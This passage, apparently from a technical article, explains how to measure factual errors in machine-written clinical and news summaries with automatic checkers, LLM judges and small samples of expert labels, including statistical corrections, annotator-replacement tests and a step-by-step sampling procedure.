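The judges also checked letters to cancer patients for errors. The least sensitive judge caught 13% of the errors that the expert had marked as major or critical. The most sensitive caught 90% but also raised many false alarms. The 95% interval for its miss rate was 5% to 18%, so a hospital couldn't rely on it alone.

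Pakull and colleagues also conclude that the judges disagree with experts most where the experts agree most, but this depends on the measure. They compared the spread of each judge's ratings with the spread of the experts' ratings, so when all the experts choose the same rating, any other choice counts as a large divergence. The average error in points fell slightly as the experts agreed more. The study left out proprietary models, so stronger judges may do better.

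### Abbreviations, doses and unstated diagnoses

Hospital notes are full of shorthand. In one example from Adams and colleagues, the summariser wrongly linked the antibiotic azithromycin to "MAC ppx", which means preventive treatment for a bacterial infection that affects people with advanced HIV. Doctors prescribe azithromycin for that purpose, so a checker that can interpret the abbreviation might still miss the error. Only the patient's notes show why this patient received the drug.

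A summary can copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong thing. Another summary wrongly combined a urinary catheter with "500 CC return", a volume recorded in the notes, and a program that only checked for matching numbers would miss the error. A wrong dose is just as hard to detect by text overlap, since "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by one character in a sentence that may otherwise match its source exactly.

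Some claims can only be checked against several notes. Chung and colleagues show a summary that says a patient was put on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock. The patient had septic shock and was on a ventilator, but other notes record that staff intubated the patient for a procedure. A note can also entail a statement that is out of date. Adams and colleagues' summariser copied the advice "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, but the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge.

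Splitting sentences into simple claims can create new errors. A summary in Chung and colleagues' study listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The language model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that test can't show.

Clinicians also accept inferences that a general reader would not. If a patient has burning stomach pain at night and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months, a doctor may reasonably record a suspected ulcer that nobody mentioned. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, studied such cases in notes that a language model wrote from 100 consultations. An LLM judge that required explicit support flagged 35.2% of claims as hallucinated, while human annotators flagged 10.4%. The judge's rate fell to 9.1% when new instructions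 allowed reasonable clinical inferences and a medical database supplied facts such as that Glucophage is a brand of metformin. The judge and the annotators may still have flagged different claims. The new instructions also told the judge to choose "hallucinated" only as a last resort, which would lower the rate by itself. Drugs, doses and durations still needed an equivalent in the conversation.

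### Omissions and unequal harm

Like FActScore, an entailment score does not account for omissions. GPT-4's plain-language summary of one trial in *FactPICO* reported that learning whether they carried a gene linked to heart problems did not improve people's diets. It left out the comparison group, which had received general advice on healthy eating. Every sentence in the summary could still pass an entailment test, but Joseph and colleagues point out that readers can't understand the result without knowing about the comparison group.

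In Adams and colleagues' study, clinicians marked an item as "missing details" when the summary mentioned it but left out something important. All the automatic scores did worst on these errors. The copying score had a correlation of 0.02 with missing details and 0.39 with items that weren't in the notes at all.

Reversing the entailment test, as Dejl and colleagues did with background texts, can catch some omissions. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) describes a system that summarises data such as sleep, heart rate and symptoms. Its developers turn each recorded field into a statement and test whether the summary entails it. This works because the fields are a fixed list of what the summary should include. A hospital stay with 24 notes has no such list, so someone with clinical knowledge has to decide what matters.

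An entailment score also doesn't reflect how much harm an error could do. Suppose two summaries have 20 sentences each. One has a wrong dose in a single sentence, and the other has harmless unsupported additions in three. If the score is the share of supported sentences, the summary with the wrong dose gets 0.95 and the other gets 0.85.

Adams and colleagues asked the clinicians which errors could harm the patient's present or future treatment. The clinicians identified 57% of incorrect details and 37% of missing details as harmful in this way, or about two critical errors per summary. Newer language models make far fewer mistakes, but many are still serious. Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of clinical summaries. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and classed 44% of these as major, so about one sentence in 155 had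 a major hallucination.

Language models can learn to estimate the risk posed by errors in medical texts, though not yet precisely. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), 12 physicians graded 840 machine-written medical texts on a four-level scale from no risk to high risk, counting omissions and misplaced certainty as well as false claims. Ten language models averaged F1 scores of 66% at separating safe texts from unsafe ones and 37% at choosing the exact level. Training on artificial errors raised these scores to 83% and 51%.

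## Combining the score with a small sample of expert labels

An entailment score that agrees too weakly with clinicians to replace them may still reduce the number of texts they have to read. How much it helps depends on what the score is for:

| Use | What the score must do | What expert labels add |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a system's error rate | Make mistakes of a known size | They measure the mistakes so that a user can correct for them |
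| Ranking systems | Make the same mistakes on every system | They show whether it does |
| Choosing texts for human review | Put wrong texts above right ones more often than chance would | They show how many errors the review misses |
| Deciding on a single text | Be right about nearly every text | They show how often it is wrong in each direction |

### Why rare errors are hard

Suppose 5% of a system's 2,000 texts are wrong, and a checker correctly classifies 75% of the wrong texts and 75% of the right ones.

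| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Right | 475 | 1,425 | 1,900 |
| Total | 550 | 1,450 | 2,000 |

The checker flags 27.5% of the texts, but only about 14% of the flagged texts are wrong. The flag rate overestimates the error rate by a factor of more than five.

The same checker can also help choose which texts to review. A reviewer will find 75 errors in the 550 flagged texts, compared with about 27 in 550 texts chosen at random.

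Whether to reject individual texts based on the score depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Rejecting every flagged text lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.7% among the texts that remain, but it discards more than six good texts for each bad one. A hospital might accept that if each rejection takes up a few minutes of a doctor's time, but a news site probably wouldn't.

### Correcting the flagged rate

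A user who knows the checker's detection rate (the share of wrong texts that it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the same share for right texts) can recover the true error rate:

error rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (27.5 − 25) / (75 − 25), or 5%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues trace this count correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests.

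The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when errors are rare. If a user assumes a rate of 22% when it is really 25%, the estimate becomes 5.5/53, or about 10%, which is twice the true error rate. If the user assumes 28%, the estimate is negative. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 800 texts labelled as correct. Labelling that many randomly chosen texts is enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.5 points without the checker.

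### Three corrections on RAGTruth

Godbole and Jia, who had found that checkers often misjudge error rates, tested three remedies on the four parts of RAGTruth. They took one of the six systems, used its human labels to adjust MiniCheck-7B, and estimated the error rates of the other five. They repeated this with each system in turn. Besides the count correction, they tried two ways of moving the cut-off. One chose the cut-off at which the flagged rate equalled the true error rate on the labelled system ("zero bias"), and the other chose the one with the highest balanced accuracy. The table shows the average size of the remaining error, in percentage points:

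| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Count correction | Cut-off for zero bias | Cut-off for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning the cut-off for zero bias helped on all four parts, while tuning it for balanced accuracy made all four worse. Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, but an error rate depends on the number of mistakes in each. If 5% of texts are wrong and the checker misses a quarter of them, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when its false-alarm rate is about 1.3%. Tuning for balanced accuracy usually allows far more false alarms than that.

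The count correction helped on one part and hurt on three, mostly because of the system that supplied the labels. GPT-3.5 made errors in only 0.8% of its sentences on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, too few to measure a detection rate. Calibrating on GPT-3.5 left an average error of 65.6 points. Godbole and Jia therefore advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors. When neither GPT model supplies the labels, the count correction beats no correction in 11 of 16 cases, but never on recent news.

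Even the best method misses by an average of 1.9 points, which is large when some systems have a true error rate of 1% or 2%. A cut-off tuned for zero bias also becomes biased when the error rate changes. With the detection rate of 75% and false-alarm rate of 1.3% from above, a system that is wrong 15% of the time would appear to be wrong 12.4% of the time.

### Correcting by the average difference

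A different approach doesn't need the detection or false-alarm rate. It scores every text, has people label a random sample, and uses the sample to measure how far the score is off on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that this gives valid confidence intervals with no assumptions about the model that supplies the scores. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, states the estimate in a form that amounts to this:

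estimate = average score over all texts + average of (label − score) over the labelled texts

Suppose the checker flags 27.5% of all texts. In a random sample of 400, experts find 22 wrong texts (5.5%) and the checker flags 116 (29%). The estimated error rate for all texts is 27.5% + (5.5% − 29%) = 4%. The checker overestimates the error rate, but it does so in the sample too, so the bias cancels.

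The weakness of this version is noise. A poor checker adds random variation of its own, and *PPI++* (2023) points out that the result can then be less precise than the labels alone. The remedy is to give the score a weight, λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average score over all texts − average score over the labelled texts)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the checker. The best weight is the covariance between label and score divided by the variance of the score, which is about 0.12 in this example. The estimate is then 5.5 + 0.12 × (27.5 − 29), or 5.3%. A worse checker gets a smaller weight, so it does little harm to the estimate.

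Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had already used this idea to evaluate summaries and answers, under its older name, control variates. They also proved that, given a random sample of judgements and the same metric, no unbiased estimate has a lower worst-case variance than theirs.

### How many labels the score saves

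When unlabelled texts are plentiful, the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to 1 − r², where r is the Pearson correlation between score and label. Squaring makes moderate correlations much less useful than they sound:

| Pearson correlation | Labels saved | Labels needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.264 | 7% | 93 |
| 0.431 | 19% | 81 |
| 0.707 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.900 | 81% | 19 |

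The values 0.264 and 0.431 are the 2020 Google study's Spearman correlations with factuality and faithfulness. The savings depend on the Pearson correlations, which could be higher or lower, so 7% and 19% are rough estimates. In the study of hospital summaries, the general entailment score had a Pearson correlation of 0.453, which implies a saving of about 21%.

Disagreement among annotators also limits the saving. Let ρ be the score's correlation with the average verdict of very many annotators. Let γ be the variance caused by annotators disagreeing about the same text, divided by the variance between texts. Chaganty and colleagues show that the share of labels still needed is

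(1 − ρ² + γ) / (1 + γ)

They measured a γ of about 1 for both the overall quality of summaries and the correctness of answers. At that level, a metric with a ρ of 0.707 reduces the number of labels needed by only 25%, and even a perfect metric reduces it by only half. The simpler 1 − r² rule already accounts for this noise if r is computed from the same kind of labels the user will collect.

Chaganty and colleagues cut annotation costs by 7% to 13% on their own data, which included 10,000 human judgements. Their metrics were word overlap and a simple measure of sentence similarity, so a modern checker should do better. They estimate that the same metrics would have saved about 30% to 40% with noiseless annotators. Better instructions can therefore help as much as a better checker. When they asked people to correct a summary instead of rating it, relative noise fell to a third of its previous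 level, though each summary cost $0.40 instead of $0.15.

The full saving also requires many more scored texts than labelled ones. With n labelled texts among N scored, it shrinks to r² × (1 − n/N). At a correlation of 0.431, labelling 200 texts out of 10,000 saves about 18%, but labelling 200 out of 400 saves only about 9%.

### When labels alone do better

The example with 5% errors allows a direct comparison of the methods. The table assumes 400 labels and a very large number of scored texts:

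| Method | 95% margin (percentage points) | Labels needed, relative to labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±2.1 | 1 |
| Count correction | ±8.5 | 15.8 |
| Average difference, weight of 1 | ±4.4 | 4.2 |
| Average difference, best weight | ±2.1 | 0.94 |
| Half the labels from flagged texts, half from the rest | ±1.8 | 0.75 |

This checker's yes/no verdicts have a correlation of only 0.24 with the truth, so even the best weight saves 6% of the labels. The count correction needs almost 16 times as many labels as counting the errors in the sample.

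Lee and colleagues work out when the count correction beats labels alone. For a checker with the same accuracy q on both classes and an error rate of e, the condition in large samples is

q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² ≤ e(1 − e)

A checker with 75% accuracy never meets this requirement. It needs about 85% accuracy when half of the texts are wrong and about 96% when 5% are wrong. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

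The last row of the table does best because it uses the checker to decide which texts people read. The 14% error rate among flagged texts and the 1.7% among the others each come from their own random sample, and the estimate weights them by the size of the two groups:

0.275 × 13.6% + 0.725 × 1.7% = 5%

This doesn't contradict Chaganty and colleagues' limit, which assumes that every text is equally likely to be annotated. It also combines two uses, since annotators spend half of their reading on flagged texts, where errors are common. Reading only flagged texts would not work, because annotators would not see the errors that the checker missed.

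### Reusing labels for new texts and other systems

The count correction has one advantage, which is that a change in the error rate doesn't bias it, because it assumes only that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose the labels come from an old batch in which 20% of texts were wrong, and the new batch has 5%. The checker flags 35% of the old batch and 27.5% of the new one. The count correction gives the right answer, 5%. The average-difference method gives 12.5% with a weight of 1 and about 17% with the weight that was best for the old batch. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, too, only the count correction remained unbiased.

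A correction estimated from one system's labelled output works for other systems only if the checker has the same error rates on all of them. Those rates may differ because checkers tend to favour copied wording. Suppose systems A and B are both wrong 5% of the time, but B copies more, so the checker's false-alarm rate is 22% for B and 25% for A. The checker flags 24.65% of B's texts. Correcting that figure with A's rates gives B an error rate slightly below zero, so B appears to make no errors.

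Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go on real data. Two LLM judges graded answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges were checking correctness, not support in a source, but the statistics are the same. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
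|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Count correction, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Count correction, labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Average difference, tuned, labels for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

With shared labels, the correction made a wrong conclusion worse, and its interval did not reveal the problem. Only the tuned average-difference method put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead. This method gives little weight to a poor judge's scores, so its estimates depend mostly on the labelled answers, and an unlucky sample of those could explain the overstatement.

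Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, separately for each system. The count correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every mistake. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, a clear warning against using one correction for both. But passing this check doesn't make a shared correction safe. On mathematics questions, the difference in J could have been chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

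A ranking needs labels from every system it includes. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a system with 5% errors and one with 8% requires about 1,050 labelled texts from each. Adding a score that has a correlation of 0.431 with the expert labels would reduce that to about 860. Larger differences are much easier to detect. Oliva and colleagues cite earlier work in which word-overlap metrics identified weak systems fairly well but struggled to separate medium-quality output from good output.

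### Tests for replacing an annotator

The corrections so far give averages, which don't help anyone who needs a verdict on each text. For that purpose, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether a judge represents a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 texts. The test then works as follows:

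1. It leaves out one annotator and compares, text by text, how well that person and the judge agree with the remaining annotators.
2. It calculates the share of texts on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge.
3. The judge wins if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
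4. After repeating this for every annotator, the judge passes if it has won against at least half of them.

The allowance grows with how much cheaper the judge is than human annotators, so it is most lenient where annotators are most expensive. That may be the wrong way round in medicine, where mistakes also do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept a different allowance if the researcher justifies it.

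None of the six LLMs tested, all from 2024, passed on SummEval's expert ratings as a whole. Most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and on consistency, the rating for faithfulness. Adding four worked examples to the prompt improved the results, and two models then beat more than half of the annotators on average.

A useless judge can pass the basic test when errors are rare. Suppose that 5% of texts are wrong, that three experts label everything correctly, and that the judge calls every text faithful. The judge does as well as the left-out expert on 95% of the texts and worse on 5%. That gap of 0.05 is far below the allowance of 0.2, so the judge passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which is the better choice for checking a system with few errors.

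*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that avoids this problem. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most a tenth. In the example above, the useless judge would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48 and fail. Different people can label different texts, as long as each text has at least three labels.

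In simulations with 100 texts, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human annotators, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 200 texts, it accepted 98% of the more accurate ones. The test needs more texts when the labels are yes/no, as they usually are for faithfulness, than when they have several categories.

On 20 real datasets, 18 LLM judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). The figure rises to 47% if each judge is scored on its best prompt, but that gives it several attempts at the same test. Results depended heavily on the dataset, with every judge passing on one set of restaurant reviews and none passing on four other datasets. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. At that level there is little agreement for a judge to preserve, and below 0.1 even a random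 judge can start to pass.

Both tests work with any automatic labels, so a user could also test an NLI model whose cut-off was fixed beforehand. Passing justifies replacing one typical annotator, but it doesn't mean the judge is as good as the consensus of three. Nor does it remove bias from the judge's error rate, so an estimate of that rate still needs correcting.

### A procedure

1. **Decide what counts as an error.** The experts need written rules, especially on true statements that the source lacks. Two or three of them should label some of the same texts, to show how noisy the labels are.

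2. **Fix the checker and score everything.** The model, prompt and cut-off should not change after labelling begins.

3. **Choose a sample size.** A first batch of about 100 labels gives a rough error rate and correlation. The number of labels needed for a 95% margin of w is then about 3.84 × e(1 − e)(1 − r²) / w². Some rounded values:

| Error rate | Margin | Labels alone | With a correlation of 0.431 |
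|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±2 points | 460 | 370 |
| 5% | ±1 point | 1,820 | 1,490 |
| 20% | ±5 points | 250 | 200 |
| 20% | ±2 points | 1,540 | 1,250 |

Clinicians who checked hospital summaries took nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. At that pace, 460 labels would take about 19 hours, and using the score would save between three and four of those hours.

4. **Draw the sample at random from the texts that the result will describe.** Sampling flagged and unflagged texts separately is fine if the estimate weights the two groups correctly. If the labels are for single sentences, the sample should consist of whole documents, and the margin has to allow for the fact that sentences from one document tend to share errors. It will usually be wider than the table suggests.

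5. **Label without seeing the score.** People who see a checker's verdict and its reasons may drift towards them.

6. **Check every system and every domain separately.** A checker that works on discharge summaries needs a new sample for radiology reports, and one that works on one language model's summaries needs a new sample for another's. Calderon and colleagues also recommend running the replacement test separately in each domain, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

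7. **Report the method along with the result.** Fiedler's checklist asks for the type of correction, the number and origin of the labels, and confidence intervals that say which sources of chance they cover. It also asks for the judge's accuracy on each class and, when comparing systems, the difference in J. If J is low or differs between systems, the report should make a weaker claim, not switch to whichever method gives the most favourable number.

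8. **For decisions on single texts, check the accepted ones.** If experts read 300 randomly chosen texts that the checker accepted and find no errors, the error rate among accepted texts is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single error in those 300 is enough to lose that guarantee.

9. **Relabel when something changes.** New labels are necessary after a change to the system, the checker or the kind of source document, and after any training that used the score as a reward. A shift in the flagged rate is another warning, but a steady rate proves little. If errors doubled from 5% to 10% while the false-alarm rate fell from 25% to 22%, the checker in the example would still flag about 27.5% of texts. A service that runs continuously therefore needs a small random sample at regular intervals, even when the scores look stable.
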